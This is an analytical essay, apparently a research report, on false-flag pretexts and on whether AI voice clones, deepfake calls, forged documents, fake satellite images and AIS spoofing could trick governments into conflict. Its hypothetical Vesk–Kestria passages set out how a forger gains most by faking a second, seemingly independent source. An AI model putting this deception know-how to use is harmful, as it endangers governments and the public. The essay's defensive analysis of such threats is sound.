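In an older case, the pretext mattered even more. In 1788 King Gustav III of Sweden wanted a war with Russia but could not lawfully start one without the consent of the Estates, the national assembly. The head tailor of the Royal Opera sewed a set of Russian uniforms, and Swedes wearing them attacked a Swedish outpost at Puumala. Gustav could then call his war defensive. He, too, wanted war before he had a pretext, but without the staged attack he might not have been able to start one that year, or at all.

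Three of the four wars would probably have come at about the same time without the fabrication. Poland would have been attacked anyway, since the army had already set a date for the invasion, and the same is almost certainly true of Finland. In Manchuria the officers would probably have found another excuse. Sweden is the exception, because the fraud removed an obstacle that King Gustav could not otherwise get past. The men behind all four frauds already knew the truth, but someone might have stopped Gustav by showing it to the Estates.

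### A pretext without a war

Operation Northwoods shows that a pretext can go unused when leaders have not decided on war. On 13 March 1962 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, sent the secretary of defence a list of ways to justify invading Cuba. Their suggestions included sinking a boat of Cuban refugees, faking the shooting down of an American aircraft and running a bombing campaign in Miami and Washington, all to be blamed on Fidel Castro's government. Three days later their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told President John F. Kennedy that the military had plans for "creating plausible pretexts". Kennedy answered bluntly that they were not discussing the use of military force, and nobody carried out any of the proposals.

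A follow-up paper from 1963 came closer to an outsider deceiving two rivals. It proposed staging a "Cuban" attack on another country in the Americas and urging that country to defend itself and call for help. Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago were listed as possible victims, partly because the planners hoped that an attack on members of the Commonwealth would turn the British public against Castro. The United States would have deceived the victim about who had attacked it, but it also wanted to join the war itself. The planners called such schemes "inherently, extremely risky" in a democracy, because so many people would have to keep the secret afterwards.

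In early 2022 American officials tried to spoil a Russian pretext for invading Ukraine by warning repeatedly that Russia would stage an attack on its own side. The Conversation's *What are false flag attacks*, written shortly before the invasion, argued that the Kremlin's main audience would be Russians rather than foreigners, and that it had easier ways to make a case for war. Russia invaded anyway. The warnings may have reduced sympathy for Russia abroad, but they could not give the Kremlin any new information.

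### When an outsider does the lying

Cases where someone deceives a government from outside are fewer, and the evidence about who did what is often worse.

An early attempt came from the United States. In June 1845, when Texas was still an independent republic, a New Orleans newspaper printed an anonymous letter reporting that Mexico planned to invade. Maddox thinks it most likely came from Commodore Robert Stockton, an American naval officer who was trying to start a war with Mexico. Stockton then used such stories to justify an American build-up on the border. Mexico did not fight, and Texas voted to join the United States. The war that President James Polk wanted began the following year over a real troop movement, not a forgery. He sent an army into land that Mexico regarded as its own, and Mexican cavalry attacked, killing eleven Americans.

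In 1954, Israel plotted to keep British troops at Suez by bombing targets in Egypt and blaming local groups. The plot, usually called the Lavon Affair, failed. About three weeks after the first bomb, a device caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria, and the police broke up the network. In October, Britain agreed to withdraw its troops. Israel never established who had given the order. The prime minister, Moshe Sharett, had known nothing about the plot. The defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned under pressure, and two later inquiries found that he had not known either.

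A year earlier, the CIA had more success in Iran. As part of its campaign to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, its agents posed as communists and bombed at least one well-known Muslim's house. The agency was an outsider setting groups within the country against each other, and it later judged that the tactic had contributed to the coup. It is unclear how much, because the CIA was also doing many other things to bring Mosaddegh down.

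There is a better case that the forged Niger documents influenced a war, though it is weaker than it first appears. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that seemed to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq. A State Department analyst suspected almost at once that they were fake. The United States did not pass copies to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors, until February 2003. The agency's staff quickly found that they were forged. One letter from 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade before. The agency's head told the UN Security Council on 7 March that the papers were not authentic, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

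Congress authorised force against Iraq in the same week that the papers reached the embassy, so they are very unlikely to have caused that decision. They may have had an earlier, less visible influence. Italian intelligence had been sending Washington reports of the supposed deal since late 2001, apparently based on the same material, and those reports helped to sustain the claim. It is still disputed who forged the papers. A former informant of Italian military intelligence sold them and said that others had used him, while the FBI concluded that the motive was money. If so, the forger was producing what buyers wanted rather than trying to provoke a conflict.

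The reported hoax call of 2008 looks more like a deliberate provocation, and it was well timed to cause a conflict. On 28 November, while Indian forces were still fighting gunmen in Mumbai, someone claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. According to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, which broke the story a week later, Pakistan put its air force on high alert. American officials heard about the threat, and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, reached Mukherjee, who denied making the call. Pakistan's information minister publicly insisted that it had come from an Indian foreign ministry number. A year later *Dawn* reported that the caller had been Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. The identification rests on unnamed officials, but it would fit the motive that Baliga and Sjöström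 attribute to militants in 2001, since a Pakistani army facing India cannot also hunt militants at home.

The 2016 Twitter exchange between Pakistan and Israel about nuclear weapons was minor by comparison, but it shows how little care a forger may need. The AWD News story attributed its threat to an Israeli defence minister who had resigned seven months before. The Niger forger had made the same kind of mistake, and in both cases a reader could have caught it by looking up who held the post.

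A fabrication came shortly before the blockade of Qatar in 2017. On 24 May, the website of Qatar's state news agency published remarks attributed to the emir, praising Iran and Hamas. Qatar said within hours that hackers had planted them, but broadcasters in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting them as real. On 5 June, those two countries, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations with Qatar and closed their borders and airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

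How to classify this case depends on who planted the quotations. Early reports pointed to Russian hackers. In July 2017 the *Washington Post* cited American intelligence officials who believed that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, the remarks were a pretext, and one of the blockading governments knew it. The demands that the four governments sent to Qatar in June 2017 also suggest that the remarks were a pretext. Among other things, they wanted Qatar to shut down the broadcaster Al Jazeera and reduce its ties with Iran. These were old complaints that did not depend on whether the emir had made the remarks.

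### How far each deception got

The table compares the outsiders' deceptions and hoaxes. It omits Texas and Iran because the effect of the deception there is too hard to separate from that of other events.

| Case | Did the target believe it and blame the rival? | What the target did | How soon the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1697 | Yes, at first | Investigated | Soon after the arrests |
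| Egypt, 1954 | The plot collapsed too early to tell | Arrested the bombers | About three weeks |
| Niger papers, 2002–03 | Some officials did | Invaded Iraq after the exposure | About five months |
| Call to Zardari, 2008 | Yes | Put its air force on alert | Probably about a day |
| AWD News, 2016 | Yes | Its minister posted a warning | Days |
| Qatar, 2017 | Disputed | Imposed a blockade after the denial | Hours |

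None of these started a war between two parties who would otherwise have stayed at peace. The first three links held surprisingly often, even when the fake was crude. The Egyptian plot broke down by accident. The other failures happened at the last link, where somebody took the time to ask whether the evidence was genuine. Nicholson had days or weeks to do this. In 2008 the question went through the United States because it could reach both sides.

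Quick exposure did not guarantee safety. Qatar's denial was the fastest of the six and seems to have achieved the least. What the targets wanted appears to have mattered more. The Maryland colonists feared the Piscataway but made money from the peace. Pakistan's leaders in 2008 feared an Indian strike and did not want one. In both places, fear led people to believe the lie but also gave them a reason to check it. The governments that invaded Iraq and blockaded Qatar had been in conflict with their opponents for years, and they did not change course when they were told the truth before acting. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, and a government's aims are easier to see once we know what it did.

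Maddox offers a way to distinguish a state that invents its own grievance from one that an outsider has fooled, although he designed it for another purpose. From eight historical provocations he draws ten warning signs, including demands that the other side cannot meet, a force already in position, condemnation within hours and an attack soon after. All of these describe the accuser. A state that invents its own grievance tends to be suspiciously well prepared for it, as the Soviet Union was with its protest over Mainila, while a government that has been fooled is more likely to be caught off guard. In the hypothetical example, Vesk would be waking its officers. An ally could learn something from that, though not much if Vesk's army was already on alert for other reasons.

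### Why nobody can count the successes

We cannot tell from history how often such deceptions work, because a war caused by a perfectly successful one would look like an ordinary war.

Failed attempts can also disappear from the record. After Nicholson held back, the file sat in Maryland's court records, and by Maddox's account nobody picked it up for three centuries. A staff that throws out a clumsy forgery may not write anything down. The Northwoods papers stayed secret until November 1997, when they came out only because a board was collecting records about Kennedy's assassination. The CIA burned nearly all its files on the Iranian coup.

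The false flags that come to light tend to be careless ones, because competent ones are less likely to be recognised. In April 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, released film of its officers arresting supposed Ukrainian assassins in Moscow. The film showed three expansion packs for the computer game *The Sims 3* among the weapons and Nazi memorabilia. The investigative journalist Eliot Higgins suggested that somebody had been ordered to get three SIM cards and misunderstood.

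Suspicion inflates the count of false flags. The Conversation's article argues that people believe in false flags more because politicians so often benefit from disasters than because false flags are common. The explosion that sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour in 1898 helped to bring on war with Spain, and reports of an attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 helped to justify the war in Vietnam. Some people have called both false flags, on weak evidence. But a country can go to war over a mistaken belief that nobody planted, and the *Maine* may well have blown up by accident.

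Maddox lists the shooting down of the Rwandan president's plane in April 1994, which set off the genocide of the Tutsi, as a provocation by Hutu extremists. He cites the roadblocks that Hutu militiamen had in place within 45 minutes and the extremists' gains from the attack, but acknowledges that nobody has identified the assassin. Being ready for a crime and profiting from it are grounds for suspicion, but someone who wanted to frame the extremists would have chosen them for the same reasons.

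The list can't be used to calculate a success rate, for two reasons. Maddox defines strategic provocation as deception meant to bring violence on one's own state, which excludes the Iroquois plot, so it appears in his introduction rather than among his eight cases. He also chose the eight from provocations that led to violence or conquest. Only two of them, Gleiwitz and Mainila, center on an attack that a government clearly staged and blamed on an enemy. The others mostly involve real troops, real agitators or inflammatory speeches.

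He also cites a larger count, a 1981 assessment of 93 strategic deceptions in twentieth-century wars. Some warning was available in 78 percent of them, yet the attacker achieved surprise in 93 percent. Most of these deceptions hid an attack rather than framing someone else for one, but they suggest that a warning is not enough if the people in charge refuse to believe it. The 93 percent figure is probably too high, because deceptions that the enemy saw through at once or that the planners dropped were less likely to be counted.

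The missing cases can badly distort estimates of how often false evidence starts a conflict. In a made-up example, outsiders try a hundred times to set rivals fighting with false evidence and succeed ten times, a true success rate of 10 percent. If historians later uncover one of the successes and thirty of the failures, the tactic seems to work about 3 percent of the time. If victims quietly discard most of the failures, and historians find five of the successes and five of the failures, it seems to work half the time.

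## Can AI imitate officials and documents well enough to mislead a government?

AI can imitate an official well enough to hold a conversation with a presidential adviser who knows the real person. There is much less evidence that it can get a government to act on what the impostor says.

### From a stiff recording to a live caller

The fake surrender video of President Zelensky from March 2022 is a useful baseline. Hackers put it on the website of Ukraine 24, a TV news channel, and inserted a matching caption into its broadcast. The forgery was less skillful than the hacking, and Fortune (2022) reported that it obviously failed to fool soldiers, whose government had already warned them about such fakes. Fortune suggested that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a convincing deepfake at the time, because it took so much painstaking manual editing.

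Less than a year later, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, judged that making such videos required much less. They thought anyone with a reasonable background in machine learning and perhaps $10,000 of computer equipment could make them in quantity and in any language. Their own research system still needed several hours to prepare for each new target.

Much of the remaining difficulty has since gone. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research, reports that software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Language models can imitate a person's writing style from published samples, and they no longer make the spelling and grammar mistakes that office staff learned to look for. One of OpenAI's smaller models could read a million tokens of a target's writing, roughly 750,000 words,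 for only 75 cents. Forgers can also run downloadable models on their own computers, where no company keeps a log of what they make.

The Zelensky video had to persuade people on its own, and anyone could replay it and look for faults. On a live call, an impostor can blame a poor picture on the connection, respond to what the victim says and steer the conversation. But the victim may ask about something only the real person would know.

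A fraudster can send thousands of messages and needs only a few to work, but a provocateur like Kestria has one general staff to convince. Cheap production lets it try several routes into that staff and surround its main forgery with supporting material.

### Can people hear or see the difference?

People cannot reliably detect synthetic voices, even when they know that some of the voices are fake and are listening for them. *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023) reports that 529 people who heard clips in English or Mandarin spotted the fakes 73% of the time, missing about one in four. Accuracy was about the same in both languages, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

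*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) also tested whether a clone passes for a particular person, which matters more for impersonation. Listeners judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time.

Results for video are no better. Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes, with about 86,000 participants, and found average accuracy of 57% for video and 62% for audio. The margins of error were wide enough that people may have been guessing. For still images, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which people correctly identified AI-generated pictures 62% of the time. They call this close to chance, which slightly understates the result, since guessing would give 50%.

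All these experiments used generators older than those available in late 2026, so people would probably be worse at spotting fakes now. But the participants were judging isolated clips with nothing at stake. An official on a call knows who arranged it and what the caller ought to want, and can judge whether the conversation makes sense. This context can help the official detect even a good fake, but it can also make a bad one more believable if the official was expecting the call.

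### What impostors have wanted from officials

In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a Zoom call with someone posing as Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. According to Punchbowl News' *Top senator targeted in sophisticated deepfake operation*, the Senate's security office thought the imitation technically sophisticated and believable. The caller raised suspicion by pressing Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia and apparently seeking comments on a candidate in the coming election. Dark Reading's *Elaborate Deepfake Operation Takes a Meeting With US Senator* recounts that Cardin and his staff ended the call and contacted the State Department, which confirmed that the man was not Kuleba, and no harm seems to have followed.

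People briefed on the investigation suspected the Russian government and thought the aim was to get a powerful senator to endorse a major escalation of the war. If Cardin had done so, the impostor would have had a real recording of him saying it, and forensic analysts would have found no sign of fabrication in his half of the conversation. Tricking a real official into saying something inflammatory may be the most useful thing a provocateur can do with a fake voice.

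The impostor who imitated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in June 2025 seems to have had a more ordinary aim. The State Department told its embassies that he was probably after information or access to accounts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025). Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, reports that he approached at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and Signal messages. One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", but Lee does not explain what exposed them. A few weeks earlier, someone had contacted politicians and executives in the name of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some heard a voice like hers, but the calls did not come from her number.

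Impostors got further in 2026. Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, a Russian duo who call themselves Vovan and Lexus and publish hoax calls as comedy, repeatedly posed as Rustem Umerov, then secretary of Ukraine's national security council. In May, Deividas Matulionis, who advises Lithuania's president on national security, spoke to the false Umerov. razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It* reports that Matulionis knew the real Umerov personally but still believed the conversation was genuine. The pranksters published the call on 1 July. In Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters*, Matulionis confirms the call, says the callers probably used AI to copy Umerov's voice, and insists he gave away no secrets.

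The same month, it emerged that Thanos Dokos, Greece's national security adviser, had fallen for the same impersonation on video. "It was live, I could see him, the way I see you now," he told a television interviewer, the Greek newspaper To Vima reported. A Ukrainian drone had recently turned up off the Greek island of Lefkada, and the impostors suggested that it could happen again. Dokos warned that another such incident would bring a very strong Greek reaction. In effect, he had threatened Ukraine over something that no Ukrainian had told him. The damage was mostly to the Greek government's reputation. Opposition parties demanded his dismissal, while the government maintained that he had revealed nothing classified. Officials then indicated that they were tightening their communication rules, according to Euro2day's *Dokos, the blunders with the pranksters and Maximos-Helleniq Energy*.

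Impostors can also fool people who work with AI. In November 2026, the Ukrainian news site Glavcom reported in *Russians posed as Ukrainian officials and deceived OpenAI* that impostors had kept OpenAI staff on a call for 17 minutes, discussing the company's military cooperation with Ukraine and its contacts with the Pentagon.

AI may deserve less credit for these successes than it gets. The Greek prime minister's office blamed "highly advanced artificial intelligence technology", but Kuznetsov ridiculed the claim, saying that they had simply written to Dokos's office from a Gmail address and received an answer. Kuznetsov has a motive to embarrass Athens, but the security analyst Triantafyllos Karatrantos (2026), in *Tabula rasa*, also argues that such hoaxes depend less on a perfect deepfake than on social engineering, the manipulation of people's trust and habits. In June 2022 an impostor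 posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, fooled the mayor of Vienna throughout a video call. Fortune reported that it was unclear whether the hoaxers had used a deepfake.

According to the Lithuanian publication Res Publica, Stolyarov and his partner posed as advisers to Germany's chancellor when they approached Reza Pahlavi, an Iranian opposition figure in exile. Stolyarov wore a fake moustache and called himself Adolf, and the two claimed that Berlin was ready to join a military strike on Iran.

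### Forged intercepts and leaked papers

Someone forging intelligence only has to deliver a file, such as a supposed intercepted call, leaked order or stolen report, without having to act a part live as an impostor on a call does. Byman and colleagues expect fakes that appear to reveal an invasion plan the victim must pre-empt, much like Kestria's recording. Poor quality may even make a fake recording more convincing, since people expect secret recordings to sound bad.

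A forged transcript that spread in December 2026 shows that a fake document may need little craft. On 1 December, an account on the publishing platform Medium with 18 followers and no other posts published what it claimed was a transcript of an October phone call between President Emmanuel Macron of France and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In the transcript, they agree that the war in Ukraine should last "until at least 2029" and that Russia must lose Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic. The post included no audio and cited no source. *Fact check* (Fornusek, 2026) notes that the English was clumsy, that a Japanese version came with no explanation, and that the Japanese text hyphenated the name of Britain's foreign intelligence service as "MI-6", as Russians do. Nobody has shown that AI had any part in the forgery.

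Russian state news agencies and senior officials repeated the story anyway, and Moscow summoned the French and British ambassadors. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said he had "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic" but gave no evidence (The New Indian Express, *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript*, 2026). On 4 December, France and Britain jointly denied that the call had taken place.

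On the same day, two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, raised the transcript with European security advisers at a meeting about peace talks. Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *'Everyone was in shock'*, could not establish whether the envoys believed it. One person familiar with the meeting thought they did not but "played along". Another said the envoys had urged the Europeans to deny it publicly if it was false, because it was causing concern in Russia.

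Fornusek found no clear evidence that the forged transcript originated in a Russian disinformation network, though London and Paris blamed Moscow. The Russian government appears to have used it as a pretext. Lavrov declared on 3 December that there was no point in talking to the two leaders, and the transcript gave him a reason to keep Europeans out of the negotiations. Any press officer could refute the forgery, but it reached the negotiators' agenda within three days because powerful people found it useful to repeat.

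More elaborate forgeries are not always more convincing. Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* describes a fake video in which Andriy Yermak, President Zelensky's longtime chief of staff, and Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top general, seem to discuss kickbacks to the American senator Lindsey Graham. If people had believed the video, it could have damaged Ukraine's relations with an important supporter. But the voices sounded nothing like the two men, and the upper half of the fake Yermak's face never moved.

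### Two sources that are really one

A careful analyst who receives a striking recording will look for a second source, and a provocateur who expects this can supply a fake one. Criminals did something similar for money in 2026, when they posed on WhatsApp as a bank's chief executive and used a lawyer's cloned voice to support the story. IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026) reports that the deception helped trigger $108 million in transfers from the bank, Fideuram, which has not recovered about €36 million of it.

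In Singapore, someone posing as a cabinet secretary contacted a victim, who then joined a Zoom call with deepfaked Singaporean officials and foreign representatives. According to Fintech News Singapore, the fake prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in closing remarks. Malay Mail (2026) adds that in this type of scam, a separate "lawyer" follows up afterwards. The same gang invented all the characters, but each made the others more believable. The victim lost at least S$4.9 million.

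This works so well because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. In the earlier example, one recording raised Vesk's estimate of an attack from 50% to 80%, because it would turn up in 20% of cases where Orland is about to attack and 5% of cases where it is not. Suppose a railway clerk in Orland then reports troop trains heading for the river, and that such a report has the same probabilities. If the two items are independent, the odds of an attack rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and Vesk's estimate rises to 94%.

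But if Kestria is behind both, the odds no longer multiply. Two unrelated fakes would coincide in only 0.25% of cases where Orland plans nothing, which is 5% of 5%. A forger who can deliver the first item can probably deliver the second as well, so the pair could turn up in as many as 5% of those cases. How often a real attack would produce both items depends on how closely genuine reports go together:

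| Vesk's assumption about the two items | Chance of both if Orland will attack | Chance of both if it won't | Vesk's estimate of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, whether real or fake | 4% | 0.25% | 94% |
| One forger makes both fakes; real reports arrive separately | 4% | 5% | 44% |
| One forger makes both fakes; real reports always arrive together | 20% | 5% | 80% |

So the clerk's report at best adds no evidence beyond the recording, and at worst the two together should leave Vesk less worried than it was before either arrived. It would be dangerous for Vesk to treat the two items as independent and raise its estimate to 94%.

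Kestria could gain more by supplying a second witness with no apparent link to the first than by polishing the recording. Vesk knows that a good forger can also make a flawless recording, so it would still have doubts, which the second witness seems to settle.

Circular reporting is analysts' term for a single claim that reaches them by several routes and looks like confirmation, as apparently happened with the Niger uranium story. It is hard to spot because intelligence services disguise their sources even from allies, so two reports from one liar can arrive under different code names.

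Forgers can also pass off false stories as independent journalism. Since 2017, hackers in a campaign known as Ghostwriter have broken into real news sites to post false stories hostile to NATO, according to Protothema's *Hackers post fake stories on real news sites "to discredit NATO"* (2020). The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) describes a false story about Macron on a counterfeit news site, published under the name and photograph of a real reporter from *Le Parisien*. The story had more than a million views before the site went down later that day.

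A trusted go-between can also unknowingly lend credibility to an impostor. Theodoros Rousopoulos, president of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), agreed to a Zoom call with a supposed Ukrainian official because a senior member of a political group in the assembly, who had also been deceived, sincerely recommended it. In a statement published by PACE, Rousopoulos says the same member later told him, to his own surprise, that the official was an AI-assisted fake.

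### What a government can check

The hoax calls targeted one person at a time and mostly asked only for conversation, which is easy to grant. An order to attack passes through many people, and some of them will ask where the information came from. Cardin had staff with him, and one enquiry to the State Department was enough to expose the hoax. In October 2026, strangers again began contacting Ukraine's partners in Umerov's name, and he asked the partners not to reply and to check through official channels, LB.ua reported in *Umerov says unknown people are approaching international partners in his name* (2026). Calling back on a known number exposes an impostor however convincing the voice is, provided there is time to call and the line is secure.

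Context is harder to forge than a voice. If Orland's army is going to cross the river at dawn, it has to move fuel, boats and ammunition, cancel leave and brief hundreds of officers. Vesk can look for these signs, and it may have an agent in Orland who knows that the commander spent the evening at his daughter's wedding. Kestria's recording has to fit facts that Kestria may not know, including which telephone the commander uses for such orders and what he calls his brigade colonels. Burnham's office had a simple check of this kind, since it publishes summaries of the prime minister's calls with other leaders.

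Theft can supply some of this inside knowledge. *FBI says Russian spies now trick Signal users into handing over their backup recovery keys* (Constantin, 2026) describes attacks that give the intruder a victim's full message history. Someone who has read a year of a commander's messages knows his nicknames and habits, and AI can use these to write a convincing order. The person who impersonated Wiles seemed to have gained access to her phone contacts.

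Checking the context helps least when Orland's troops are already at the river for an exercise, because their fuel and boats will be there too and will seem to confirm the recording. Officers also sometimes give accurate evidence too little weight, as the planners in NATO's deepfake exercise did.

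## Can AI fake satellite images and other sensor data?

If Vesk distrusts the recording of Orland's commander, it can check the river for signs of an attack. A satellite image of boats massed on Orland's bank would convince many officers, so Kestria has a reason to forge one. AI can now make such an image in seconds, but it is much less useful for making Vesk's own sensors show the same boats.

### Three routes to false data

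Kestria could publish a fake picture and claim that a satellite took it. It would need only an image generator and somewhere to post the result, so almost anyone could do the same.

It could also send false signals to a real sensor, which would record them accurately. How hard this is depends on the sensor. Ships and airliners broadcast their own positions over open radio systems, and states, shipowners and hobbyists have falsified such positions. A military radar instead measures echoes of its own pulses, so producing convincing false echoes takes specialised equipment within range of the radar, and few groups outside the armed forces have it.

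Kestria could also change data inside Vesk's own computers after working sensors had collected it. It would have to break into a closed military network, such as one that carries warnings of nuclear attack, recruit an insider, or tamper with equipment before delivery. Probably only a capable intelligence service could do that, and few examples are public. The best known is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010 while showing the operators normal readings. Stuxnet hid a real attack. Inventing one is harder in one respect, because staff check alarming readings but not normal ones.

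A government that buys satellite images also has to trust the seller. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes an aerial image of Volkel, a Dutch air base, bought by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen reported in 2013 that the image showed trees, fields and invented roads in place of a weapons storage area. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported a similar case on Yandex Maps, a Russian service, where copied squares of forest covered a military site near St Petersburg. Other providers' images showed the buildings. Both edits hid something real, but a supplier could add a fake missile launcher in the same way. A digital signature would reveal changes made after the company signed the image, but not changes the company itself had made.

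### Fake satellite pictures

People faked satellite images before AI made it easy. In 2014 Russian state television showed a supposed satellite image of a fighter jet firing at MH17, the Malaysian airliner that came down over eastern Ukraine. Analysts soon identified it as a fake. *Deep fake geography?*, published in 2021 by the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues at the University of Washington, was an early study of how AI could make such images. They trained a neural network to generate satellite images of part of Tacoma, a city near Seattle, that made it look like Seattle or Beijing.

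Five years later, doing the same thing took no training. On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth, which let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a hospital in Gaza with a bomb crater, among other things. "Nothing was refused," he told Brumfiel (2026), in *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*. The news agency AFP generated images of a bomb crater in Russia and an Islamic State training ground in Syria, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026). Google withdrew the feature a day after launching it.

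The withdrawal removed only the most convenient tool, and forgers had been using others for at least a year. After the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, France 24 (2025) examined a satellite image of India's Adampur air base that pro-Pakistan accounts had posted as proof that Pakistan had destroyed an air defence battery. Someone had added the two craters in the image, which had more than a million views on X. On 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, the imagery analyst Damien Symon exposed a doctored picture of the base by comparing it with recent ones.

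In March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, the state-aligned *Tehran Times* posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The German broadcaster DW traced the "before" picture to a February 2025 Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain. In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape. Chopra (2026) points out in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* that a row of parked cars was in the same place as a year earlier. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* adds that Google's detection tool found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put in their images.

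These giveaways came from a careless forger, who chose the wrong base, left the cars unchanged and used a generator that marks its output. Another fake from the same war showed American jets bombing decoy aircraft that Iran had painted on the ground, but its coordinates were gibberish. A third showed burning Qatari oil tanks with almost identical plumes of smoke. A more patient forger could avoid all these mistakes, and comparing the image with another picture of the same place would then be the better test.

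That test takes time. Islam reports in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* that the painted-aircraft picture was on Facebook by 6 March, and Chopra reported its exposure on 9 March. Vesk has only until dawn, and even this fast fact-check took three days.

Real damage nearby can make a fake harder to dismiss. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed the damage. Two missiles had also hit the base in Qatar. Someone who knew this might reasonably have believed the *Tehran Times*.

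A genuine picture can also mislead, and a test for AI-generated images won't detect that. In June 2025 a report claimed that a Pakistani strike had damaged an Indian Su-30 fighter at Adampur. According to The Week (2025), Symon found that the picture dated from March, before the fighting, and showed a MiG-29 undergoing maintenance. The soot on the ground was normal for a place where crews test engines.

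Almost all of these pictures were propaganda aimed at the public, supporting one side in a war already under way. American commanders could check on their own radar by contacting the base. Matt Korda used Google's tool to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), he says he thinks such images are unlikely to start wars on their own or influence what militaries target, but can easily cause panic and sway opinion. This seems right for states that have their own satellites.

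### Ships and aircraft that report their own positions

Large ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio that repeatedly broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed so that other ships can avoid them. Antennas on shore and in orbit pick up the broadcasts, and public websites turn them into maps. Aircraft have a similar system called ADS-B. The UK Defence Journal explains that ADS-B has no authentication, so an aircraft can broadcast another aircraft's identity. AIS has the same weakness. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, says in *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (Simon, 2021) that securing AIS would mean replacing hundreds of thousands of radios.

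The position a ship broadcasts usually comes from GPS or another satellite navigation system. A receiver calculates its location by timing faint signals from several satellites, and false signals can make it calculate the wrong one. The ship then broadcasts the error without anyone aboard intending to deceive. Researchers at Georgia Tech found 22 hot spots of this interference in a study of 367,000 ships (RNTF, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots*, 2026). They detected it in the Red Sea months before the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025 (Waqas, *367,000-Ship Study Finds Global GPS Spoofing, Red Sea Activity Before Grounding*, 2026).

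The most worrying false tracks involved warships that were not broadcasting. In February 2021 nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst, found a pattern in those messages that real broadcasts lacked, and searched a global database for it. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports that he found suspect tracks for nearly a hundred naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. He confirmed 15 cases, from seven countries, by checking satellite images of the places where the ships were supposed to be. One track put the aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, but a satellite image from that day shows none of them.

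Some of the tracks depicted provocations. Eleven warships from NATO countries and their allies appeared to enter Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, and two Russian warships appeared to enter the waters of Ukraine and Poland. On 18 and 19 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate HNLMS *Evertsen* appeared to sail from Odessa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Bateman (2021) reports in *HMS Defender* that a live webcam showed both ships still in Odessa, roughly 300 km away. Four days later *Defender* did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. *Defender* was broadcasting its true position this time, but Bergman points out that if it hadn't been, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

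Nobody has established who made the tracks. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst, read the *Defender* voyage as a warning to the Royal Navy. Humphreys first suspected Russia, then noticed that Russian ships had false tracks too. He thought Russia might have included its own ships to deflect suspicion, or a third party might be responsible. If a third party made them, the tracks would be close to a fabricated provocation between rivals, because each side appeared to be intruding on the other. But no government is known to have acted on a false track. Warships usually switch AIS off on active duty, so a navy has little reason to trust it over its own radar.

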